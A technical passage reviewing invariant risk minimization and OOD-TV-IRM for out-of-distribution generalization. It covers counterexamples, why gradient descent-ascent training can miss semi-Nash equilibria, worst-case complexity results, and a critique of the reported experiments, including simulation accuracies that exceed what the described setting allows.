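Two different correlations are enough to expose a single unreliable feature, but with several unreliable features, the number of environments matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows this for a simple model of classification. The label y is 1 or −1, and all features are Gaussian given the label. The invariant features have the same mean, up to the sign of y, in every environment, while the means of the d unreliable features change between environments. The classifier receives an invertible function of all these features, with unlimited data from each of E environments, so there is no sampling error.

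If that function and the feature extractor are both linear and E > d, the solution of the original IRM problem uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If instead E ≤ d and the environments' means are linearly independent, a predictor that uses unreliable features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

A made-up case with two environments and two unreliable features shows why. Each feature has noise of variance 1. In the first environment their means are 1 and 0.5 times the label, and in the second they are 0.5 and 1 times the label. Each feature's link to the label changes, but their sum has a mean of 1.5 times the label in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. With balanced labels, the sign of the sum predicts the label correctly about 86% of the time. If both links reverse in a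 new environment, the same rule is correct only 14% of the time. A third training environment in which both means equal the label would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features behaves the same way in all three.

The result from Rosenfeld and colleagues predates OOD-TV-IRM but applies to it directly. The stable combination has no variation, so its penalty is zero for any weight network. Adding it to the invariant features lowers the training loss and therefore the worst-case objective G, so the predictor that uses only invariant features cannot be a semi-Nash equilibrium in this case. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only unreliable features can make fewer training errors than the best invariant one. In the example, this happens if the invariant features alone give less than about 86% accuracy. They expect complex data, such as images,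 to have far more unreliable features than environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unreliable features close to the training environments and behaves like ERM elsewhere. With 1,000 unreliable features of unit variance, one version differs from the optimal invariant predictor on fewer than one in a trillion training inputs. No realistic data set would contain such an input, so the two predictors would have identical measured loss and variation, and the weight network would have no difference to respond to. Yet in an environment far enough from all the training ones, this predictor matches ERM on almost every input, and if the unreliable links reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time. The construction shows only that such a predictor exists, so training might still find a better one. Training environments that nearly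 cover the space would rule out the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or DRO to do just as well in that case.

### Zero slope without invariance

Some failures persist even when the training environments are diverse enough. One occurs in the sign-flip problem that Chen and colleagues used, where IRMv1 selects a predictor that is not truly invariant. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) calculate the losses for a version with two features. The first feature is the target with its sign flipped 10% of the time in every environment. The second is the target with its sign flipped 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% after the shift. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

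| Predictor | Loss, 20% flips | Loss, 25% flips | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero slope in w, lowest training loss | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues find that as IRMv1's weight λ increases, its solution moves smoothly from ERM toward the third predictor and relies more and more on the second feature. Raising λ therefore increases the loss after the shift. A semi-Nash equilibrium with a very high weight limit would also reach the third predictor, since V is zero there. The higher loss in this example comes from the predictors' confidence rather than their accuracy, since the first three always choose the same label.

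Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments in this family determine which predictors have zero slope in every environment in the family. Adding training environments in which the second feature flips less than 28% of the time does not change which predictor is chosen.

The original constraint can also select the wrong predictor. In another of their examples, two features are each invariant, but IRM can choose only one predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 in unseen environments. The difference is small, but the example shows that a stable relation between features and target does not guarantee a stable loss.

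Whether invariance in training extends to other environments depends on how the environments are related. If a parameter θ describes them all and the probabilities vary continuously with θ, Kamath and colleagues show that even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the observed range. If the probabilities are analytic in θ, their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two training environments are then enough for the original constraint, provided that inputs and targets take finitely many values. For the zero-slope condition, their proof requires infinitely many environments. Training may therefore not need to cover every environment in a regular family, but the modeller needs some reason to believe that the family is regular.

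The zero-slope condition can also fail with finite samples. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which the condition yields the right predictor and change the flip rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The condition then yields only the prediction 0. They suggest that the weight may need to grow with the sample size at a suitable rate.

### A positive result for the original problem

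The original IRM problem does reach the worst-case goal under some conditions. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The distribution of the target given X₁ is the same in every environment, and everything else can change in any way. They prove that for squared error every solution of IRM's two-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk if

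- features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant across all environments,
- the training data together cover all values of X₁,
- the feature space has at least as many dimensions as X₁, and
- the target has a continuous probability density given X₁, which also varies continuously with X₁.

The proof first shows that the expected target given X₁ is the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. It then shows that any continuous feature invariant across all environments must be a function of X₁. Minimising the training loss over such features therefore recovers that predictor. A second theorem covers classification with cross-entropy and replaces the last condition with the requirement that at least two labels remain possible for every value of X₁.

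This result is compatible with the failures above. The first condition fails in Rosenfeld and colleagues' setting when there are too few environments, because a combination of features is stable in training but not elsewhere. It also fails in the one-feature example when both training correlations are 0.8. The example with two invariant features uses a narrower family of environments, whereas Toyota and Fukumizu allow so many changes that only functions of X₁ stay invariant. They leave open when the first condition holds in their setting, and they assume that the two-level problem can be solved exactly.

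The theorem does not apply to the semi-Nash equilibrium, because it requires the whole distribution of the target, given the features, to be the same across environments. V = 0 requires only a zero slope in each environment, and an equilibrium with a finite weight may not satisfy even that. The Nash equilibria in the game of Ahuja and colleagues coincide with IRM's invariant predictors, so the guarantees that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for those predictors apply to them too. Wang and colleagues prove no comparable link between semi-Nash equilibria and invariant predictors.

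### Which shifts the penalty can register

The variation penalty can guard against a shift only if some of the same change appears between the training environments. The table assumes squared error and a high limit on the weight.

| Change after training | Does V register it in training? | Likely result at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A link that varied in training weakens further or reverses | Yes, unless other features cancel the variation | The model mostly drops the feature, as with correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 |
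| A link that was constant in training changes | No | The model keeps the feature at any weight, as with two correlations of 0.8 |
| Unreliable features change together in a new way | No, if some combination of them was stable | The model may rely on that combination |
| Only the inputs change, and the link between reliable features and target holds | No need | A model that uses only those features stays accurate where training data covered their values |
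| The target becomes noisier | No | The loss rises for every model, but the best use of reliable features stays the same |

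## Why gradient training can miss the equilibrium

Every result about the equilibrium so far assumes that training reaches it. Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues guarantees only that a semi-Nash equilibrium exists. The deployed model is the point where gradient training stopped, which may not be the equilibrium.

### The two updates

Wang and colleagues train the two networks in turns. Step k consists of

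1. Φₖ₊₁ = Φₖ − η₁ · (gradient of g in Φ, at Ψₖ and Φₖ), then
2. Ψₖ₊₁ = Ψₖ + η₂ · (gradient of g in Ψ, at Ψₖ and Φₖ₊₁),

where η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates. The feature extractor moves first and the weight network responds to the new Φ, as in the definition of the equilibrium. But the weight network takes only one small step uphill, whereas the definition requires its best response.

The gradient in Φ is a sum of three terms:

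- the gradient of the training loss L,
- λ times the gradient of the variation V, and
- V times the gradient of λ in Φ.

Moving against them lowers the training loss, the variation and the penalty weight respectively. The last term is the incentive to shrink or rearrange Φ's parameters just to get a smaller weight. (In the ℓ1 form, the size of the risk's slope has a kink where the slope is zero, and Wang and colleagues set its derivative to zero there.)

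The gradient with respect to Ψ is V times the gradient of λ, so a plain gradient step raises the weight λ in proportion to the remaining variation V. If the maximising player trains λ directly in the one-feature regression with the ℓ2 penalty, a learning rate of 0.01 raises λ by about 0.00025 per step near s = 0.79, where V is about 0.025. The equilibrium drops the unreliable feature once λ exceeds 25, and going from 1 to 25 at that rate would take about 95,000 steps. If the feature extractor has already reduced V to 0.0001, each step adds only a millionth to λ.

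Even if the weight λ reaches its ceiling, it may do so too late for training to find the equilibrium. While λ is below about 3, training loss plus λV has only one minimum, near s = 0.79, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Above 3, a second minimum appears at a smaller s, and above 25 this second minimum is the lower one. But the minimum near 0.79 never disappears, because V also has a local minimum at s ≈ 0.787. If λ rises gradually from a low value to 100, small gradient steps leave s at 0.787, where the worst-case objective G is about 2.88. The semi-Nash equilibrium is at s ≈ 0.003, where G is about 1.00. After the shift, the trained model has a loss of 2.41, barely better than the 2.44 from ordinary training.

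In this example, the maximising player ends up at an exact best response and the minimising player's choice is a local minimum against it, so training has found a local Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium fails the second condition of the definition, which requires Φ to minimise G over all choices. If the weight had been held at 100 from the start, training from any s between 0 and about 0.41 would have led to 0.003.

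### A convergence theorem without a destination

Wang and colleagues note that the smoothness and convexity of g are usually unknown, so the learning rates have to suit the task. They prove in Theorem 3 that the parameters converge under a schedule in which each player divides its gradient by the gradient's length and, at step k, multiplies the result by 1/kᵖ, for some p greater than 1. Step k then has length 1/kᵖ, or zero if the gradient is zero.

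The division cancels V in the weight network's step, so the slow growth described above affects only plain gradient steps. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, also removes most of the dependence on V. However, the factor 1/kᵖ shrinks the steps over time, and when p is greater than 1, their lengths 1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … add up to a finite number. Neither player can ever get further than that from its starting point.

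The proof of Theorem 3 uses only this fact. If the remaining steps add up to less and less, the parameters must settle down, so Wang and colleagues conclude that Φₖ "converges to some point". The proof does not use the loss, the penalty or the equilibrium conditions, so it would still work if both players moved in the wrong direction or in random directions.

The theorem also bounds the number of iterations needed to come within a given distance of the limit, wherever the limit is. For a distance of 0.01, the bound gives:

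| p | Furthest either player can move | Iterations in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.645 | about 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.61 | about 40,000 |
| 1.1 | 10.58 | about 10³⁰ |

A larger p makes convergence look faster because the players stop sooner. If λ is again a single trained number that starts at 1, then with p = 2 it can never exceed 2.645, far below the 25 at which the equilibrium of the one-feature example drops the unreliable feature. For any weight that low, the only minimum in s is still the one near 0.79. The limit is tighter for a weight network. The CelebA network has 131,633 parameters, and if each may lie between −1 and 1, its best responses are at corners of that set, about 363 away from the centre. Training that starts at the centre can cover this distance only if p is below about 1.003.

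In the two-number game at r = 0.5, gradient training can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium of any kind, or even a stationary point. This happens when training starts at (ψ, φ) = (0.5, −0.5) and follows the schedule with p = 2. In the first step, φ rises by 1 to 0.5, and ψ stays put because its slope is zero when the two numbers are equal. In the second step, φ rises to 0.75 and ψ falls to 0.25. After that, both numbers fall by 1/k² in step k and converge to about (−0.14, 0.36). The slope of g at that point is 0.36 in φ and −1 in ψ, so either player could still do better with a small move.

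Subgradient methods, which handle functions with kinks, usually require step lengths that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. Steps of length 1/k meet this condition. A method that uses them to minimise |x| from x = 10 reaches zero after about 12,400 steps and then stays within a shrinking distance of it. Steps of length 1/k² have a finite sum, so the method converges to about 8.36, where the slope is still 1. In one of their guarantees, Jin and colleagues use a step size of γ/√(T+1) for T + 1 steps. These step sizes add up to γ√(T+1), which grows without limit as the run gets longer.

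Theorem 3 therefore doesn't support the claim that OOD-TV-IRM's training reaches a semi-Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also didn't always use the theorem's schedule. They trained with Adam in their simulation, and on Colored MNIST they used Adam for Φ and the theorem's schedule only for the maximising player.

### Where the two-number game ends up

Better step sizes would not be enough. If both players take very small steps at the same speed and can move freely within the interval from −1 to 1, then at r = 0.5, φ moves at the rate 1 + 2ψ − 3φ and ψ moves at the rate 2(ψ − φ).

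From (0.5, −0.5), ψ and φ both rise. ψ reaches 1, the edge of its range, when φ is about 0.32, and stays there because its slope still points outwards. φ continues towards 1. Training ends at (1, 1), where g is 0 but G is 4, the highest value G takes for any positive φ.

From (0, 0), φ first rises to about 0.21 because the training loss pulls it towards 1. ψ is now below φ and moves away from it, down to −1. φ then falls as well, following ψ, and stops at −1/3. Training ends at (−1, −1/3), where G is 8/3.

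A run ends at (1, 1) if it starts with φ no greater than 2ψ − 1, as it does from a quarter of the square, and at (−1, −1/3) otherwise. No run ends at φ = 0, where G has its minimum of 1.5, even if it starts there. A run that starts at the semi-Nash equilibrium (1, 0) goes to (1, 1), and one that starts at the other, (−1, 0), goes to (−1, −1/3).

Choosing φ = 0 is right only against an opponent who can jump between ψ = 1 and ψ = −1, and a player who uses local gradient ascent never makes that jump.

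Exact inner maximisation removes this problem. It sets ψ to its best response before every step of φ, and φ then moves down the slope of g. That slope is also the slope of G, which is 3φ + 1 for positive φ and 3φ − 3 for negative φ. If φ starts at −0.5 and step k has size 0.2/k, the next six values of φ are 0.40, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02, −0.03 and 0.08. φ keeps crossing zero by smaller and smaller amounts, and converges to 0. ψ never settles, because it switches to the opposite end whenever φ crosses zero. This doesn't matter here, because either end forms a semi-Nash equilibrium with φ = 0.

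The method succeeds partly because G is convex in this game. Jin and colleagues analyse it for objectives that are not convex in the minimising player's choice, x. They assume that f and its gradients change at bounded rates, and that an oracle returns, for every x, a y whose value is within ε of the maximum. After T steps, gradient descent on x then finds, on average, a point close to an approximately stationary point of the worst-case objective. The error has one part proportional to 1/√T and another proportional to ε.

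However, a stationary point of G need not be its global minimum. In the one-feature example with the ceiling at 100, the exact best response is λ = 100 for every s, so the oracle is trivial, but descent from s = 0.8 still stops at 0.787.

### Going in circles

Training can also fail to converge. The standard example is g = ψφ, where ψ and φ can be any real numbers and the only saddle point is (0, 0). The player minimizing g moves φ toward the opposite sign from ψ, and the player maximizing g moves ψ toward the same sign as φ, so each player's adjustment gives the other a reason to move.

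Suppose the players start at φ = 1 and ψ = 0 with a step size of 0.5. If both move at once, φ becomes 1 − 0.5 · 0 = 1 and ψ becomes 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The next three pairs (φ, ψ) are (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1.375) and (−0.44, 1.5). The players spiral away from the saddle point because each step multiplies their distance from it by √1.25. A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

If the two players take turns, as in OOD-TV-IRM, the orbit stays bounded. Their pairs of values go round an ellipse about once every twelve steps and never come closer than 0.89 to the saddle point at (0, 0). The table gives the distance from that point, with a third method for comparison.

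| Step | Both at once | In turns | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 100 | about 70,000 | between 0.89 and 1.16 | 0.00003 |

Gradient descent on a single function with small steps cannot cycle, because each step lowers the function's value and a closed loop would have to return to its starting value. In a game, one player's moves lower g and the other's raise it, so a path can return to its starting point. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, regard this as a key difference between minimisation and min-max problems. The function's value measures progress along a path of improving moves in a minimisation problem, but in a min-max problem the same values can recur, so they indicate very little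 about progress.

The OOD-TV-IRM objective does not rule out cycles when λ depends on both Φ and Ψ. If λ depended on Ψ alone, there would be no cycles, because V is never negative and the maximising player would always push the weight up. Now suppose that λ = 1 + ψφ, with ψ and φ between −1 and 1, while L and V stay constant at 0 and 1. The weight is never negative, and the game is 1 + ψφ, which has the same gradients as the bilinear game. The first layer of the published weight networks similarly multiplies each parameter of Φ by parameters of Ψ, so the feature extractor can lower the weight by changing the signs of its parameters, and the weight network can raise it again by matching them. Whether real runs cycle is an empirical question.

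The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, breaks the cycle by looking ahead. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients at the trial point. They then use those gradients to take the real step from the original point. In the example, the trial point is (0.5, 1), where the gradient already pushes φ down, so the first real step leads to (0.5, 0.75) instead of (0.5, 1). The method provably finds a saddle point if g is smooth, convex in φ and concave in ψ, and the step size is small enough.

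Without those conditions, extragradient can converge to the same points as ordinary descent-ascent. With small steps, its fixed points are exactly the first-order stationary points, so in the two-number game it can stop at (−1, −1/3) or (1, 1) but never at φ = 0.

Averaging is another partial fix. When the players of ψφ move in turns, their average position over many rounds approaches (0, 0), even though their latest position never does. Averaging helps less with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

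### A faster maximising player

Training more often compromises between single steps and exact maximisation by letting the maximising player move faster than its opponent. Jin and colleagues study this using a ratio γ, where y moves γ times as fast as x for the same slope. Their result concerns the stable points of this process, meaning those it returns to after a small disturbance.

The function f(x,y) = −x² + 5xy − y² has a local minimax point at (0, 0), but whether training settles there depends on γ, the ratio of y's step size to x's. In the limit of very small steps, x moves at the rate (2x − 5y)/γ and y at the rate 5x − 2y. Training circles the point forever if γ = 1, spirals away from it if γ is below 1, and spirals into it if γ is above 1. The maximising player, y, therefore only needs to be slightly faster than x for training to converge.

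Jin and colleagues show that, for any fixed γ, some function has a local minimax point that is not stable, and some function has a stable point that is neither local minimax nor its counterpart with the roles reversed. As γ goes to infinity, the stable points and the local minimax points become almost the same. Every strict local minimax point is eventually stable, and every point that stays stable is local minimax unless the second derivatives of f in y are degenerate at that point (roughly, f is flat in some direction of y).

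For OOD-TV-IRM, that exception covers every case to which the theorem could apply. A higher final bias in the weight network always raises λ, so the slope of g in that bias is zero only if V is zero. If V is zero, g does not depend on Ψ, so its second derivatives in Ψ are also zero. Every interior stationary point of g is therefore degenerate. The theorem deals with stationary points where both gradients vanish, so it does not apply if Ψ is at the edge of its allowed set. Jin and colleagues' result predates the method, and Wang and colleagues do not claim it. It would be the natural justification for giving the weight network more steps or a higher learning rate, but it does not apply here.

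In the two-number game, extra speed can even do harm. If ψ moves much faster than φ, it reaches the end of its range on its own side of φ before φ has moved far. Every start with ψ above φ then leads to (1, 1), so half of the square leads to the worst possible outcome instead of a quarter. This happens because ψ still climbs locally, and moving faster does not make it find its best response.

### When exact best responses go wrong

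Exact best responses by both players do not guarantee convergence either. If the players in the two-number game at r = 0.5 take turns playing their best responses, they move from ψ = −1 to φ = −1/3, then ψ = 1, then φ = 1, and then back to ψ = −1. This cycle repeats forever and never reaches φ = 0. The successful method also used exact best responses for ψ, but it moved φ only a small step before updating ψ again.

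That game has no Nash equilibrium, but Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the same cycling can occur even when a Nash equilibrium exists and has all the desired properties.

The analysis covers adversarial training of a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1. Given y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. An adversary can shift each feature by at most ε. The learner minimises the hinge loss, which penalises wrong and weakly confident predictions, plus a penalty on large coefficients. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average link to the label.

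Suppose a feature has mean 0.01 and the adversary can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. If the learner gives the feature a positive coefficient, the adversary shifts it against the label, and its mean becomes −0.01. The learner retrains on the shifted data and switches to a negative coefficient. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, its mean becomes 0.03, and the learner returns to a positive coefficient. Balcan and colleagues prove that the coefficient of a non-robust feature can never keep the same sign two rounds in a row. They also prove that training doesn't converge if the data contain enough such features, each with a positive mean below ε/2 and bounded variance, and the penalty on coefficients is large enough.

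Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, and all its Nash equilibria have the same classifier. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean. This removes the feature's average signal, so the learner gives it a coefficient of zero. Any other shift would be just as good for the adversary, since a feature with a zero coefficient doesn't affect the loss. But if the adversary used the full shift of ε, the learner could lower its loss by using the feature again. Alternating training always applies the full shift, so it never reaches the equilibrium.

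In an experiment on synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that is correct 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unperturbed data and 0% under attack. The equilibrium classifier would score 70% on both. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, a learner that took five gradient steps per round had about 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds. A single step per round gave a much better result, and each additional step made it worse by bringing the learner closer to its exact best response.

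Balcan and colleagues address this by writing the adversary's best response into the loss as a formula. Against a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the true label's score, which depends on the sign of the feature's coefficient. The learner can therefore minimise its worst-case loss directly. Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution ignores all non-robust features. In the synthetic experiment, this method reached 70% accuracy with and without an attack. On the digits, it reached about 80% under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating training. The formula is exact only for linear models, and they leave neural networks to future work.

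OOD-TV-IRM has a similar shortcut, which Wang and colleagues do not use. Since the largest weight Λ(Φ) has a closed form for most of their weight networks, one could drop the network and minimise L(Φ) + Λ(Φ)V(Φ) by ordinary gradient descent. This would prevent cycles between the players and stop the weight from lagging behind. It would also make explicit the bound B on the network's parameters, which the user has to choose anyway. However, local minima of G, such as the one at s ≈ 0.787, would remain.

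### How hard the search is in general

Daskalakis and colleagues show that in a broad class of problems, no algorithm is likely to work efficiently, even for a much easier target than a semi-Nash equilibrium, so a better algorithm may not fix these failures.

The target is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is small enough relative to ε and to the rate at which the gradients change, such a pair always exists, and finding one is equivalent to finding a point where projected gradient descent-ascent barely moves. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole set of allowed choices, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. For example, there is no solution for (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1.

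Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the search is PPAD-complete for small δ. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The defining problem of the class is to find the other end of a path, given one end, in a network far too large to write down. The other end must exist, but the only obvious way to find it is to follow the path. Computing Nash equilibria in general games is equally hard.

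Another bound, which does not depend on any unproven assumption, applies to algorithms that can only query the value and gradient of f at points they choose. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when the required precision and the smoothness of f are moderate. In plain minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε.

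The proof relies on coupled constraints, where one player's available choices depend on what the other has chosen. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* shows how much these constraints matter.

That 2024 paper proves that the search is PPAD-hard even for bilinear functions, for which it is easy when each player has its own fixed set of choices. In OOD-TV-IRM, Φ and Ψ have separate sets of choices, so neither result applies directly.

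*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, since neither player's choice limits the other's options. It covers symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same set and swapping their choices reverses the sign of f. Such a game always has a first-order stationary point at which the two players make the same choice. Finding one approximately is PPAD-complete, even if f is quadratic. So two players using the same algorithm cannot always reach a stationary point in polynomial time, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient solution.

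OOD-TV-IRM is not symmetric in this sense, because its players control different numbers of parameters and play different roles. In March 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues described the complexity of the general case with separate sets as wide open. All of these complexity statements concern the worst case, and a particular training run may converge quickly. But they explain why nobody can offer a general guarantee for gradient training like those for minimisation. Even if training reached a stationary point, that point might not be a semi-Nash equilibrium.

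### Searching for the global solution

Some recent methods aim to find the global minimax point itself. *EXOTIC* (Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee, 2025) presents one for problems where f is convex in the minimising player's choice x but need not be concave in the maximising player's choice y. The method requires f to be continuous and to grow without limit as x goes to infinity. The set for x must be closed and convex, and the set for y closed and bounded.

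The method reformulates the problem so that the maximising player commits first. If x consists of d numbers, the min-max value stays the same as long as the maximising player can name d + 1 replies and then use whichever is worst for x. In the two-number game d is 1, so two replies are enough. With only one reply, the maximising player's best choice at r = 0.5 is ψ = −1, which guarantees it 4/3. If it names both −1 and 1, the minimising player faces the larger of two parabolas, which is lowest at φ = 0, with a value of 1.5. Gradient descent-ascent cannot reach this semi-Nash solution.

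EXOTIC then searches over sets of replies. It divides the space of these sets into regions, solves a convex minimisation at one point in each, and subdivides the regions that could still contain the best value. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the error shrinks towards zero as the amount of computation grows, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. They report that gradient methods missed the global solution on their test problems and that EXOTIC did better.

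The conditions exclude OOD-TV-IRM as published, because the training loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The method also has a version for problems that are concave in y but not convex in x, but that version does not apply either, because the softplus output makes g convex in the weight network's final bias. Size would also be an obstacle. The CelebA feature extractor has 8,225 parameters, so the reformulation would need 8,226 replies of 131,633 numbers each, or more than a billion numbers in all.

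## What the experiments measured

No theorem shows that gradient training reaches a semi-Nash equilibrium, so the practical evidence for OOD-TV-IRM comes from its test scores. Wang and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of seven data sets and reported means and standard deviations. For five of the data sets, they gave both the average score over the test environments and the score in the worst one.

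Wang and colleagues mainly compared learned penalty weights with fixed ones. They took four older methods that use a fixed weight and compared each with a version that learns it. Two of them, IRM and its ℓ1 version, IRM-TV-ℓ1, use environment labels. The other two, ZIN and its ℓ1 version, Minimax-TV-ℓ1, infer the environments from side information. Wang and colleagues also ran three other methods that need no environment labels: EIIL and TIVA, which infer environments in other ways, and LfF, which uses a deliberately biased model to train a less biased one. They did not include plain training (ERM), so their tables don't show whether any of these methods beats it.

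### Learned weights against fixed ones

In the simulation, the models predict a yes-or-no label from a mixture of stable and unstable features. In CelebA, smiles are correlated with gender. Landcover consists of satellite time series, and the models train on places outside Africa and are tested on new places both inside and outside it. In the house-price task, the models train on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and predict prices for houses built from 1951 to 2000. The table gives the ℓ1 results as per cent accuracy, except for house prices, where it gives mean squared error (lower is better).

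| Data set | Environments | Mean, fixed λ | Mean, learned λ | Worst, fixed λ | Worst, learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | labelled | 87.1 ± 2.0 | 89.4 ± 1.5 | 86.2 ± 2.1 | 88.8 ± 1.7 |
| Simulation | inferred | 75.6 ± 7.4 | 83.8 ± 4.2 | 69.3 ± 9.7 | 78.1 ± 6.1 |
| CelebA | labelled | 77.5 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 1.6 | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 75.6 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA | inferred | 68.8 ± 1.9 | 70.4 ± 3.6 | 55.4 ± 3.0 | 61.8 ± 5.8 |
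| Landcover | labelled | 64.2 ± 2.0 | 66.7 ± 1.8 | 63.9 ± 2.1 | 66.4 ± 2.0 |
| Landcover | inferred | 65.7 ± 2.2 | 66.0 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 1.8 | 65.7 ± 1.5 |
| House prices | labelled | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |
| House prices | inferred | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract only that the learned weight is better "in most situations", but in their tables it is better in all 46 comparisons. That total counts both penalty forms, all seven data sets, and mean and worst scores separately. The comparisons are not all independent, since the mean and worst scores come from the same runs.

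The size of the advantage varies a lot. On Landcover with inferred environments, the difference in mean accuracy is only 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points if the ten runs are independent. The gain in the worst CelebA environment with labels is 1.0 point, a little over one standard error. The house-price gain with labels is more convincing, at about four standard errors. These standard errors cover only the variation from run to run, and a different sample of houses could change the result by more.

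Some competing methods outperformed the two OOD-TV-Minimax variants that infer environments. On Landcover, EIIL reached 66.5% on average and 66.1% in the worst environment, slightly above both variants. On CelebA, TIVA reached 77.0% and 72.8%, compared with 76.1% and 69.0% for the better variant, which uses the ℓ2 penalty. EIIL's worst-environment score was also higher, at 72.4%. Wang and colleagues write that their methods win in all eight cases on these data sets, but this refers to comparisons with the fixed-weight counterparts.

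In the house-price task, methods that infer environments from the year of construction did better than methods given ten-year bins as labels, so the bins may not be a useful division. The weight network in this task also ends in a linear layer instead of softplus, so its output could be negative. A negative weight would reward the feature extractor for more variation. This may never have happened, because gradient ascent pushes the weight upwards, but Wang and colleagues do not report the weights that training produced.

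### An accuracy above the ceiling

The simulation scores almost certainly do not come from the setting that Wang and colleagues describe, because no predictor could achieve them there.

The data have a stable feature X_v, which is positive or negative with equal probability. The label Y is 1 or −1 and equals the sign of X_v with probability p_v. The unstable feature X_s is centred on Y with probability p_s and on −Y otherwise. Added noise then extends X_v to five features and X_s to ten. In training, p_s is 0.999 in the first half of the period and p_s⁺ in the second half. Wang and colleagues report using p_s⁺ = 0.9 and p_v = 0.8, which they call the most challenging setting. The four test environments have the same p_v, with p_s equal to 0.999, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.001.

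These four values form two pairs, 0.999 with 0.001 and 0.8 with 0.2, and each pair adds up to 1. Within a pair, the unstable features indicate opposite labels in the two environments, equally strongly. A fixed predictor applies the same rule in both, so any accuracy it gains from these features in one environment is lost in the other. That leaves X_v, and even knowing its sign exactly would give only 80% accuracy, which the noise can only lower. No fixed predictor can therefore have an expected mean accuracy above 80%.

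OOD-TV-IRM with the ℓ1 penalty has a reported mean accuracy of 89.4%, and eight of the eleven methods in the table exceed 80%. Sampling error cannot explain these results, because even with only 1,000 test points per environment, it would typically move a predictor's mean accuracy by about 0.6 points.

A simple explanation is that the description swaps p_s⁺ and p_v. If p_v = 0.9, the ceiling is 90%, and every score is below it.

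More recent results from nearly the same team are consistent with a swap. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Total Variation Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) states the same values, p_s⁺ = 0.9 and p_v = 0.8, but this time OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1 averages 76.4% accuracy, and every other method in the table is also below 80%.

The published network sizes contain similar mismatches. For CelebA, the weight network correctly has one input for each of the feature extractor's 8,225 parameters. In the simulation, a linear model with 15 features and a bias has 16 parameters, but the weight network has 11 inputs. For Landcover, the listed layers add up to 11,782 parameters, but the weight network has 173,574 inputs. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning the simulation in both settings would be a direct check.

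If the values were swapped, the 2025 experiment tested an easier problem than the one described, though the method still did well on it. A model that ignored the unstable features could then reach at most 90% in every environment, and learning the weight raised the mean from 87.1% to 89.4%, about four-fifths of the possible gain. In the 2026 results for the harder setting, learning the weight raised the mean from 75.1% to 76.4% and the worst score only from 70.4% to 70.5%, over three runs with standard deviations of roughly two to three points.

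### Baselines that change between papers

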